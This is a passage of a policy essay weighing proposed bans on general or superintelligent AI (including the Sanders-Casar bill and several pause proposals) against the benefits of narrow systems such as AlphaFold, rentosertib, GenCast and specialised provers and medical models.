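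The driving system is autonomous and highly capable, but it isn't general, so its maker could expect this protection. If the company replaced it with a general-purpose agent that drove the cars, negotiated with insurers and managed the fleet's finances, the company would have to pay for any harm the agent did, even if its engineers had taken every known precaution. It could still decide the extra generality was worth the risk, but it would have a financial reason to keep the system specialised.

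Liability does not require anyone to draw an exact line before a system exists, because a court can look at what the system did and how its developer built it. But a court can only act after the harm, and a company can pay no more than it has. This makes liability a poor defence against a catastrophe, which is why Aguirre's caps and his proposal for tiered regulation matter. Before building the most dangerous systems, developers would have to guarantee that those systems would be safe and controllable. Less powerful or more specialised systems would get oversight in proportion to their risk, first from national regulators and eventually also from international ones.

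In 2026, Aguirre suggested wording that exempts narrow AI more directly, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). Developers could continue to build "narrowly-scoped AI tools", as well as tools they reasonably expect to be well below the best current systems at software development, hacking and acting autonomously. Before building anything with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy, a developer would have to convince a capable independent authority that the system was sufficiently aligned, controlled and supervised.

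This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it deals sensibly with the medical chatbot and other specialised products built on general models. A chatbot based on an older model could qualify as a tool well below the frontier even if the regulator refused to call it narrow. But the wording would also seem to permit the search program, which is as narrow as a tool can be. Aguirre compares tools below the frontier with the frontier in software development, but does not set the same condition for narrow tools. A narrow tool that was extremely good at improving other AI would therefore pass, although he warns that AI as good as human researchers at AI research would probably cause runaway growth in capability.

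### A ban on traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to the search program. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September. Their earlier summary counted systems that only matched human performance as superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that under the introduced text a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports that a system must exceed human ability. A general system that only equalled people would no longer count as superintelligence, though other parts of the bill could still forbid it.

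A system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This part of the definition does not require generality, but few narrow systems would meet it. A genome model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but it can't plan or carry out an attack.

The rule on precursor traits is much more likely to affect narrow AI. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and a company may not use one internally.

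The search program has the first trait if it works well. The test doesn't consider range, so its makers could not defend it by showing that it is small, or that it can't write a sentence or recognise a face. Much would depend on how "greatly" is interpreted. A program that made training 5% faster would probably be legal, while one that made it ten times faster probably would not. Developers of chip-design software might have to ask the same question, since better chips also speed up AI research.

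The hacking trait raises a similar problem for computer security. Companies pay specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A narrow program that did this automatically would make its customers safer, but it would do this by getting around restrictions and into computers. A sensible bill would distinguish authorised from unauthorised break-ins. The sponsors' summary lists "unauthorized cyberattacks" among the capabilities that the new agency should ensure are removed, which suggests that the sponsors did not intend to stop security testing.

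There is good reason to ignore range when a system automates AI research, because even a narrow system could be dangerous if it helped to build a general one. Scher and colleagues worry that AI systems doing AI research could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. Someone who wants to prevent this has little reason to exempt every narrow system. The trait test covers the kind of narrow AI that most directly defeats the purpose of a ban, but it also makes the legal status of many ordinary tools uncertain.

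The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which another of the sponsors' summaries defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan. The pause would begin immediately. Once the planned Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from it. The driving system is above this threshold, so under the summary's definition its maker would have to stop work, as chatbot developers would, and later apply for a charter.

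The sponsors' one-page summary contains no exemption for narrow AI. A protein predictor would remain legal because it stays below the threshold and has none of the traits. For most specialised developers, this has the same effect as an exemption, but they would have no clause to rely on if a prosecutor disagreed.

The bill would allow training runs ten times larger than the MIRI draft would, but it is stricter about existing systems. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let people keep using current models, while the bill would make it illegal to possess a model with even one of the listed traits, regardless of when it was trained.

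Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company. The sponsors compare these punishments to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason points out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. A person is generally reckless if they knowingly ignore a serious risk, even if they do not want the result. The makers of the search program could be guilty if they suspected that it would greatly accelerate AI research and sold it without finding out.

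The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal, with advice from a board of AI experts. The department would presumably say which tools it considered to have a precursor trait. In a criminal case, however, a court would decide whether a tool had one, and it might interpret "greatly" differently.

### The argument over the bill

The sponsors argue that the possible harm is too great to wait for. Sanders compares AI development to a race towards a cliff, in which the sensible response is to brake rather than "ease up on the gas pedal". He also objects to letting the heads of a few technology companies set the rules. Some of those companies' employees agree with him. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be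 gambling on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

Reason objects that the bill punishes people for what an AI system could do rather than for harm it has done. This is unconvincing as a general principle, because laws already forbid people to make and own nuclear weapons, and acting only after someone used one would be too late. The same would be true of superintelligence if it is anywhere near as dangerous as the sponsors believe.

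Reason's better argument about clarity is that the sponsors' own description of today's leading models would make those models illegal. The magazine concedes that people could dispute whether the recent acceleration at Anthropic was great enough to qualify, but the bill forbids automating AI research even if doing so doesn't greatly accelerate it. Sanders and Casar may well want to outlaw these models. If so, the pause on systems above 10²⁵ operations would add little at the frontier, since the strongest models would already be illegal.

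The sponsors could clarify the rule by limiting it to systems that automate the whole research process without human help. That would exempt chip-design software and most coding assistants, and probably the search program as well, because people would still choose what to build with its discoveries. They could instead apply the traits only to general-purpose models, which would protect every developer of narrow AI but leave out specialised systems built to speed up AI research. Any wording that reassures developers of narrow AI seems likely to let through some of the systems that worry supporters of the ban.

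Marcus is an unusual opponent of the bill, because he wants a federal AI agency and would accept a pause, perhaps for several years. He objects to a permanent ban that applies only to the United States, because he thinks it would certainly make the country fall behind. He prefers Aguirre's wording, under which companies could earn permission by meeting a high safety standard, whereas only Congress could lift the bill's ban. Supporters of the ban might answer that nobody yet knows what would meet such a standard, and that a regulator under commercial pressure could accept less than it should.

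The bill would commit the United States to seeking agreements with other countries and to using export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the domestic ban would apply whether or not these efforts succeeded. Scher and colleagues, who want a much stricter halt than Marcus does, share his concern about acting without other countries. They estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Other countries may follow, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban.

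Marcus also calls the bill naive about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Under a definition based on beating people at "most" tasks, an AI system might qualify if the list of tasks were largely written exams but not if it included plumbing and childcare. A regulator would have to choose the list, and Marcus fears that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. Finally, he objects that the bill concentrates on hypothetical dangers and neglects the harm AI does now. Narrow systems can also do some of that harm, for instance by misidentifying a suspect's face, and a ban on superintelligence would not address it.

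He published these criticisms on the day of the announcement, when the definition still included systems that merely matched people. The introduced version is somewhat narrower, but it is still permanent and still requires someone to measure AI against human performance.

### A pause that keeps general AI

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, needs no exemption for narrow AI because it leaves very capable general-purpose AI in use. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation in the form of a scenario. In the scenario, somebody would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

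In the scenario, AI continues to improve, mostly because developers have more computing power, while the governments hold back better algorithms. This is nearly the reverse of the MIRI draft, which restricts algorithms but also caps training runs and tracks chips. The driving system would probably be legal under Plan A, since the plan accepts large amounts of computing power. The search program would be much less welcome, because it produces the better algorithms that the governments are trying to hold back.

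The authors also describe a longer halt, called Plan S, which one reader understood as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. In the online discussion of the scenario, one author called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A". Their preference for Plan A seems to rest partly on doubts that a treaty would last. As another reader summarised the argument, the authors expect any treaty to break down eventually and the race to resume. The time a treaty gains is therefore valuable mainly for alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what people intend, and Plan A relies on general AI to help with that research.

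A critic replied that people could use a longer halt to raise human intelligence, then leave the decision about superintelligence to wiser successors. The author thought a large increase across the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years, and he worried that a smaller group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. This is a reasonable objection to one use of the extra time, but a weaker argument against a long halt in general, since he also named other ways the world could become better prepared, such as better public understanding and monitoring methods.

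Another critic thought Plan A too lenient about research. He wanted to stop researchers from sharing advances in AI, and would ideally make it illegal to fund AI research or train people to do it, while leaving existing models in use. Such a ban would also end most work on narrow AI. The author replied that restricting what researchers can publish would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and developers' safety claims, but he was open to stricter measures if they gained enough political support.

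The table compares the five proposals and applies each to the imaginary driving system and search program.

| Proposal | Main restrictions | What stays legal | Who decides doubtful cases | Large driving system | Small search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval above 10²²; limits on AI research | Existing models, small runs, exempted narrow applications | A technical body under a council led by the US and China | Needs an exemption | Probably forbidden as research |
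| PauseAI | No general AI above GPT-4's level unless its safety is guaranteed | Narrow AI, though large models may need approval | An international agency | Allowed with approval | Allowed, but publication limits may come later |
| Aguirre | Caps on computation; strict liability for systems with all three properties | Tools below the caps, with lighter rules for specialised ones | Regulators, and courts after harm | Allowed if below the caps | Apparently allowed |
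| Sanders and Casar | No superintelligence or precursor traits; pause at 10²⁵ FLOP and above | Systems below the threshold with none of the traits | A new federal department and the courts | Paused, then needs a charter | Forbidden if it greatly accelerates AI research |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence delayed to 2040; slower progress in algorithms | Very capable general AI as well as narrow AI | The US and Chinese governments | Probably allowed | Probably restricted |

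## Which benefits narrow AI could deliver without general AI

What people would lose under a ban on general AI depends on how much narrow AI could do in its place. Aguirre thinks it could do a great deal. His argument in Keep The Future Human comes down to five premises, though he does not number them:

1. Most of what people want from AI lies in identifiable domains, such as medicine and energy.
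2. Specialised systems can do the machine's share of the work in those domains.
3. Human experts can do the rest.
4. The main loss is time.
5. People can end a delay if they change their minds, but nobody can undo a catastrophe.

Aguirre makes this case for Tool AI, which can include general-purpose models. Anyone who wants to permit only narrow AI also has to show that experts could manage without a general-purpose assistant.

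### What people want from AI

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a well-known essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what AI could achieve if all goes well in five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Specialised systems suit parts of the first two. For example, laboratories can measure a protein's shape, so developers can score a model's predictions and train it to make better ones. Developers have no comparable way to score plans for ending a war or governing a country well.

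Narrow AI can also help with more mundane problems, such as energy use. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says its AI cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 30%.

Narrow AI is less suited to everyday help. Somebody might ask a chatbot about a tenancy agreement and then a spreadsheet, and much of its value is that they don't need a separate product for each. People would keep this benefit if a ban left existing models in use, as Scher and colleagues propose. If a ban removed those models, narrow systems would not easily replace it. Aguirre's claim about identifiable domains is therefore much stronger for science and engineering than for everyday tasks.

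### AlphaFold

Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply, but they used to need years of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars to find a single protein's shape with X-rays. Researchers spent about 50 years looking for a way to calculate the shape from the sequence. Entrants in a contest called CASP predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In November 2020, according to the University of Cambridge, the contest's organisers declared that AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with nearly three for the next best entrant.

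AlphaFold was also fast. Hassabis told the interviewer Cleo Abram in April 2026 that his team had been planning a server to take scientists' requests. During a meeting about it, he worked out that at ten seconds per protein, DeepMind could predict the shapes of all 200 million known proteins within a year. One computer would have needed more than 60 years, but DeepMind had many. DeepMind put the results online for free, and more than 3 million researchers now use AlphaFold, according to Fortune (2026).

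AlphaFold has given researchers protein structures they lacked the resources to find, including those of proteins in crops and in the parasites that cause malaria and Chagas disease. Teams have also combined AlphaFold with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring of proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Hassabis has compared AlphaFold's output to a billion years of PhD work, but this overstates the time saved, because it assumes that somebody would otherwise have spent five years on each protein, and most would never have been studied.

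Progress on drugs has been slower. Abram said she had struggled to find a medicine she could take today that AlphaFold had helped to develop. Hassabis replied that most of the work was still on understanding diseases, although some drugs had reached clinical trials. He called a protein's structure "only one small part of the drug discovery process". Chemists also have to find the right place on the protein to attack, design a compound that sticks to it, and make sure the compound does not stick to any of the body's 20,000 or so other proteins, since that could cause side effects.

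Isomorphic Labs, which Google set up to build on AlphaFold, is developing specialised systems for these steps too. Its software proposes a compound, predicts how it will bind, and revises it, so chemists only have to test the best candidates in the laboratory. The company had 18 or 19 drug programmes by the time of the interview. In February 2026, more than five years after the CASP result, its cancer drugs had not reached human trials, though it hoped to start some by the end of the year.

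AlphaFold is strong evidence that a narrow system can do important science without a general-purpose model, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Laboratories had already published well over 100,000 protein structures for it to learn from, and researchers could check each new prediction by experiment. Biologists still had to decide which proteins mattered and what to do about them.

### Rentosertib

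Rentosertib, an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is closer to reaching patients. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills untreated patients within two or three years. Approved drugs can slow the decline but do not reverse it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule.

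To choose the target, a program called PandaOmics combined measurements from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials. Researchers set it to look for kinases, a family of proteins that drugs can often block, and to favour ones that were new to this disease. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. The developers had checked the method by training it on data from before a certain date and testing whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. This check measures how well the program anticipates the industry's interests, but because most of the industry's drugs fail, it doesn't show that the chosen targets will lead to drugs that work.

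To design the molecule, chemists chose which pocket on TNIK to block and specified a chemical bond that the drug should form there. A second program, Chemistry42, generated structures to fit, and the chemists chose some of these to make and test. The first molecules that bound tightly to TNIK broke down quickly in liver tissue, interfered with liver enzymes, and dissolved poorly. Further rounds of design produced rentosertib, which the team tested in mice and rats and then in 78 healthy volunteers.

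The work from choosing a target to naming a candidate drug took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for early drug discovery at two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. People still did the laboratory work and made many of the decisions. PandaOmics's methods include generative pretrained transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, so a regulator might have to look inside the program before calling it narrow.

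The first trial in patients was promising but small. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that 71 people took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out changed by an average of +98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) among the 18 who took the highest daily dose as a single pill, and by −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) among the 17 on placebo.

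The groups differed by about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the 95% range for that difference between slightly below zero and nearly 250 ml, so chance could still explain it. Seven of the 18 patients on this dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive. About half the patients were also taking one of the approved drugs, and Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, acknowledges that the resulting subgroups were too small to support firm conclusions.

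In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that usually comes before approval. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and compare a daily dose with a placebo over 52 weeks. Even if the drug works, approval is probably several years away.

Trials therefore limit how much time a faster design process can save. Hassabis says developing a drug takes ten years on average, and most of that time would remain even if discovery were instant. Better predictions of which drugs will work could help more. Only about 10% of drugs get through all the clinical stages, and doubling that rate would halve the number companies had to test in trials for each approval. AI had not yet achieved this when the rentosertib results came out in 2025. AJMC reported that drugs found with AI were failing in Phase 2 about as often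 as others, and that none had passed Phase 3.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a better test of how quickly a narrow system can become useful, because forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right. In conventional forecasting, a supercomputer starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. Small errors in that estimate grow quickly, so forecasters run the calculation dozens of times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results diverge.

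Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in *Nature* in December 2024, learns to forecast from past weather. Its developers trained it on records from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. It was more accurate than the leading conventional system of its kind, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. It could produce one 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single AI chip. The European Centre has since started running its own AI forecasts alongside its physics model.

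GenCast, an AI weather model, still depends on physics models. Each forecast starts from an estimate of current weather that combines satellite and ground observations with a physics model, and physics models also helped reconstruct the historical weather GenCast was trained on. People maintain the instruments and decide whether to evacuate a town. None of this requires a general-purpose model, and people benefit as soon as a weather service adopts the forecasts, without a decade of trials.

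GenCast and AlphaFold had large amounts of good data and a clear way to score predictions. Much of biology has neither. Amodei, who used to work in the field, complains that even very large biological datasets are noisy and often don't record which cells a protein came from. More accurate modelling cannot recover information that nobody collected. Someone has to invent better ways to measure it, and Amodei thinks general AI would be much better at that than a narrow tool.

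### Amodei's virtual biologist

Amodei envisions a "virtual biologist" that would do everything a human biologist does, including designing experiments, directing laboratory robots or human assistants to run them, and inventing new methods. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and developers could run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He thinks people underestimate AI's value to medicine because they picture a program that only analyses data.

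He bases his case on how he thinks biology advances. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress. Most of these discoveries are tools that let scientists measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make them, often more than one each, and he takes this as a sign that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general way to edit genes.

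If a shortage of talent is holding biology back, a vast supply of artificial talent should speed it up. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make discoveries in biology at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He does not expect much more than that, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Aguirre replies that the world already has biologists and nuclear physicists, and that AI should bring out the genius of millions of people rather than replace them with "a million digital geniuses". When he won his Nobel Prize, Hassabis similarly predicted incredible things from "the best scientists paired with these kinds of tools" (telephone interview, *Demis Hassabis*, Nobel Prize website). But if Amodei is right that very few people make the important discoveries, giving everyone better tools may help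 less than Aguirre hopes.

Amodei's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. The same scientists may keep succeeding partly because early success brings them money and good colleagues. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity now, but scientists in the 1980s knew about thousands of other curiosities that never led anywhere. He also points out that the scientific community held up some discoveries, including mRNA vaccines, by failing to support the people working on them. Better funding could fix that without AI. AlphaFold fits his description of a discovery that opens a field, so human researchers building narrow systems can produce at least some of the breakthroughs he wants.

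Reaching his numbers for cancer would also take more than speeding up current trends. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks AI could make reductions of 95% or more possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. To achieve a 95% reduction in his five to ten years, AI would have to find better treatments than the trend implies, and find them sooner.

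But he argues persuasively that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. Rentosertib needs another year-long trial because its results are uncertain. A much better researcher, human or artificial, might find a drug with an effect large enough to show in a small trial. If general AI could do this regularly and narrow AI could not, the difference between them would be far greater than the year or two that Insilico saved.

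### The order Hassabis would have preferred

Hassabis wants to build AGI, but he would have preferred narrow AI to deliver much more first. He told Abram that in his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked on the last stages together, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step. This would have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer". In the meantime, he said, "we could have created many types of AlphaFolds and Isomorphics", and these might have produced cures for cancer, new materials or new sources of energy.

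He thinks the reason this did not happen is that language turned out to be easier for AI than almost anyone had expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT, it became hugely popular, and the companies ended up in what he calls a "ferocious commercial pressure race". He also sees advantages in this. Progress is faster, the public can use models only a few months behind those in the labs, and millions of users find faults that a company's own tests would miss.

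His preference supports part of Aguirre's argument. He led the work on AlphaFold, and he believes that many more systems like it were possible and would have been worth delaying AGI by ten or twenty years. But he wanted AGI to come later, not to be permanently replaced by narrow systems. He also expected the narrow systems to use algorithms from AGI research, which would have continued throughout. A ban that stopped that research might leave fewer algorithms for them to use.

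### The cost of waiting

Aguirre accepts that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that cures would be of little use if AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society. If AGI has benefits that nothing else can provide, he thinks people can wait until someone can build it safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

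About 60 million people die each year. That adds up to around 600 million in ten years, or 7% of everyone now alive, and closer to 15% in twenty years. "Almost everyone" is fair for a short delay but less fair for a longer one, particularly for people who are already old or ill.

AGI would not have saved all of them, and narrow AI might save some. A simple formula gives the number of deaths that a delay fails to prevent:

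deaths = D × (g − n) × t

Here D is the number of deaths a year, g is the share that general AI would eventually prevent, n is the share that narrow AI would prevent anyway, and t is the length of the delay in years. Suppose general AI would prevent half of all deaths and narrow AI a tenth. A ten-year delay would lead to 60 million × 0.4 × 10 = 240 million additional deaths. That is about 3% of the world's population, so judged by deaths alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than three percentage points.

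The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If narrow AI could prevent 40% of deaths, the same delay would lead to 60 million extra deaths, and reducing the risk by less than one percentage point would justify it. If general AI turned out to be little better than narrow AI at medicine, waiting would lead to almost no extra deaths. A twenty-year delay would double the number of extra deaths in each case. The formula also counts preventing a death at 90 the same as preventing one at 20, and leaves out everyone not yet born. Including them would usually make the case for waiting much stronger, since extinction would prevent them from existing.

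The calculation assumes that the delay makes AI safer. Ten years of good research on how to control AI might reduce the risk by far more than three percentage points, but a delay in which nobody learned anything useful would only postpone it. Hassabis's version of the delay has an advantage because scientists would have spent the time studying the systems they were building. A strict ban on research would give up some of that knowledge to keep the systems further from being built.

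A delay may also be harder to reverse than Aguirre suggests. The Sanders and Casar bill has no end date, and Congress could fail to repeal it even if the danger had passed. A disaster that general AI might have helped to prevent, such as a severe pandemic, could also strike during the delay. Narrow AI would offer some protection, since the kinds of tools that design drugs can also help to design vaccines. People who died during the delay would still have lost their chance to benefit from general AI, whatever later governments decided.

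## Whether specialised systems can keep up with general models

Specialised systems lead in protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. General-purpose models have overtaken most specialised systems in programming and mathematics, and the evidence in medicine is mixed.

Comparisons between specialised and general models are hard to interpret because people call very different systems specialised. AlphaFold was built and trained only to predict molecular structures, but many specialised products are general-purpose models that a company has fine-tuned or guides with extra software. If one of those products outperforms a general model, that is only weak evidence that narrow AI can keep up.

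### Why breadth can help with a single task

Learning one skill often makes another easier to learn, which researchers call transfer. A coding model that plans delivery routes needs logic and arithmetic, and has to understand what the customer asked for. If it has already learned these skills from other text, it needs far fewer examples of route planning.

A general-purpose model also has more data to learn from than a specialised one. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. A theorem prover trained only on human-written Lean would probably have had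 less training data than this one proof contains, while Claude could also learn from textbooks, research papers and ordinary programs.

Many uses can share the cost of a general-purpose model. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and serves a thousand kinds of work, each needs to contribute only $1 million on average. A specialist company in a market worth $20 million a year could not justify spending $1 billion on its own model, even if that model would be slightly better.

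### What favours a specialised system

Some skills are hard to learn from text. Ordinary writing doesn't include the coordinates of a protein's atoms or the air pressure at every point on a global grid. Developers with plenty of such measurements can design a network around them, and training it on novels too would probably add little.

Small models are also cheaper and faster, and a hospital can run one on its own computers. A system that gives only a few kinds of answer is easier to test. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights that sorts patients' online requests. After training on the hospital's own records, it beat a medical language model and a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights. The larger models had no training on those records, so the comparison favoured the small one. But the job depended on the hospital's administrative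 rules, and more medical knowledge did not help much.

The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicts that a thousand narrow networks would beat a single AGI at any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. That may be right, but equal resources are unrealistic. General-purpose models usually get much more data and computing power because so many customers pay for them.

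### Finance and programming contests

BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights that Bloomberg built for financial work, was an early test of whether a specialised model could keep up. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4, which did better on most of the tests without any special financial training. GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of multi-step questions about company finances, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done better because it was larger.

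Much smaller systems beat both models on some tasks. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 95% at classifying commodity headlines, against 86% for GPT-4. An older statistical method scored 83 out of 100 at finding names after training on similar financial agreements, but only 17 after training on other text. The small systems did well when they had labelled examples of almost exactly the same task.

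*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares specialised strategy with general ability. OpenAI gave o1, a general-purpose model, extra training in programming and wrote a strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Its software divided each problem into its scored parts and had the model write thousands of programs. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the contest's limit.

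This system scored 213 points out of 600. Choosing programs at random would have scored 156, so the strategy helped. But o3, a later general-purpose model, scored 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, with only a simple rule for choosing submissions. During training, it had learned on its own to check its work by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one.

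OpenAI also trained o3 with much more computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality. Contest strategies can still be useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia researchers used a similar strategy to bring a weaker general-purpose model to gold-medal level at IOI 2025.

Members of the same team then fine-tuned two general-purpose models on solutions written by a third, DeepSeek V4 Flash (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). With one attempt per problem, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score on IOI 2025 from 22% to 49%, but the larger one's only from 46% to 51%. GLM 5.2, a general-purpose model that the team had not fine-tuned, scored 66%.

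For IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues adapted the larger model further and had it revise its programs after each round of feedback. It scored 535 out of 600 under the contestants' time and submission limits, beating the best human score of 498. Specialising clearly helped, but the team started from a general-purpose model.

### Mathematics

Theorem proving ought to suit narrow AI, because Lean can check every proof and developers can train on those that pass. Small specialised provers have become very efficient. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that its prover, with 4 billion weights, solved 86% of test problems, while another specialised prover about 167 times its size solved 82%, with each given 32 attempts per problem. On PutnamBench, a harder set of problems from an undergraduate contest, the smaller prover solved only 93 of 672, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

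In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 to solve 670 of them. They connected it to Lean through a simple loop in which the model edits a proof, reads Lean's errors, and submits the proof when it seems finished. If a separate checker rejects the proof, the model summarises what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or reaches its spending limit.

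Cheaper general-purpose models also did well in this loop. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 of 100 advanced algebra problems, compared with 34 for the specialised prover Leanstral 1.5. With a spending limit of about 30 cents a problem, it also solved 50 of 100 formal versions of research conjectures with known solutions, the same number as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Moalla and colleagues took the specialised provers' scores from earlier publications, so the budgets may have differed.

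Comparing two systems that run the same model is fairer, though it tests specialised software rather than specialised models. Goedel-Architect plans a proof, divides it into smaller results, and gives each to a separate agent. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 597 Putnam problems in four tries at an estimated cost of $1.47 a problem. The simple loop solved 598 in one try at $1.08. Moalla and colleagues see this as an instance of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's claim that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built around human expertise.

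*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests in which general coding agents were substantially better at proving programs correct than models specialised in proofs. Good tools still made a difference. The best agent, Numina, which adds a mathematical search tool and other aids to Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 159 of 183 problems in one set, while Claude Code with different Lean tools solved 136.

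Being able to check answers therefore helps narrow AI less than one might expect, because a general-purpose model can use the same checker and also draw on what it has learned elsewhere about constructing an argument.

### Medicine

General-purpose models do best on many written tests of medical judgement. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 38 language models real cases from online medical communities and scored the answers against physicians' advice. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. Baichuan M3 still beat some well-known general-purpose models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. An older OpenAI model graded the answers, which may have favoured GPT-5.2, although the grader had to follow specific criteria for each case.

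These comparisons do not show that medical training is useless, because medical and general-purpose models also differ in size and generation, as *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out. Comparing a medical model with the general-purpose model it came from is more informative. *Medmarks* (2026) found gains on most of its datasets, and *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports improvements of about 17% and 20% for two small models. But the best average score in the same study went to Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with no medical fine-tuning, so a medical developer can improve on its starting model and still lose to a better general-purpose one.

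Specialised training helps most with images. Google built MedGemma by adding medical text and images to the training of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared MedGemma with Gemma 3 and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for chest X-rays, which are scored out of 100 with penalties for missed findings and false alarms. For the two written tests, the team used a text-only version of MedGemma.

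| Test | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina images | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Tissue images | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Skin images | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
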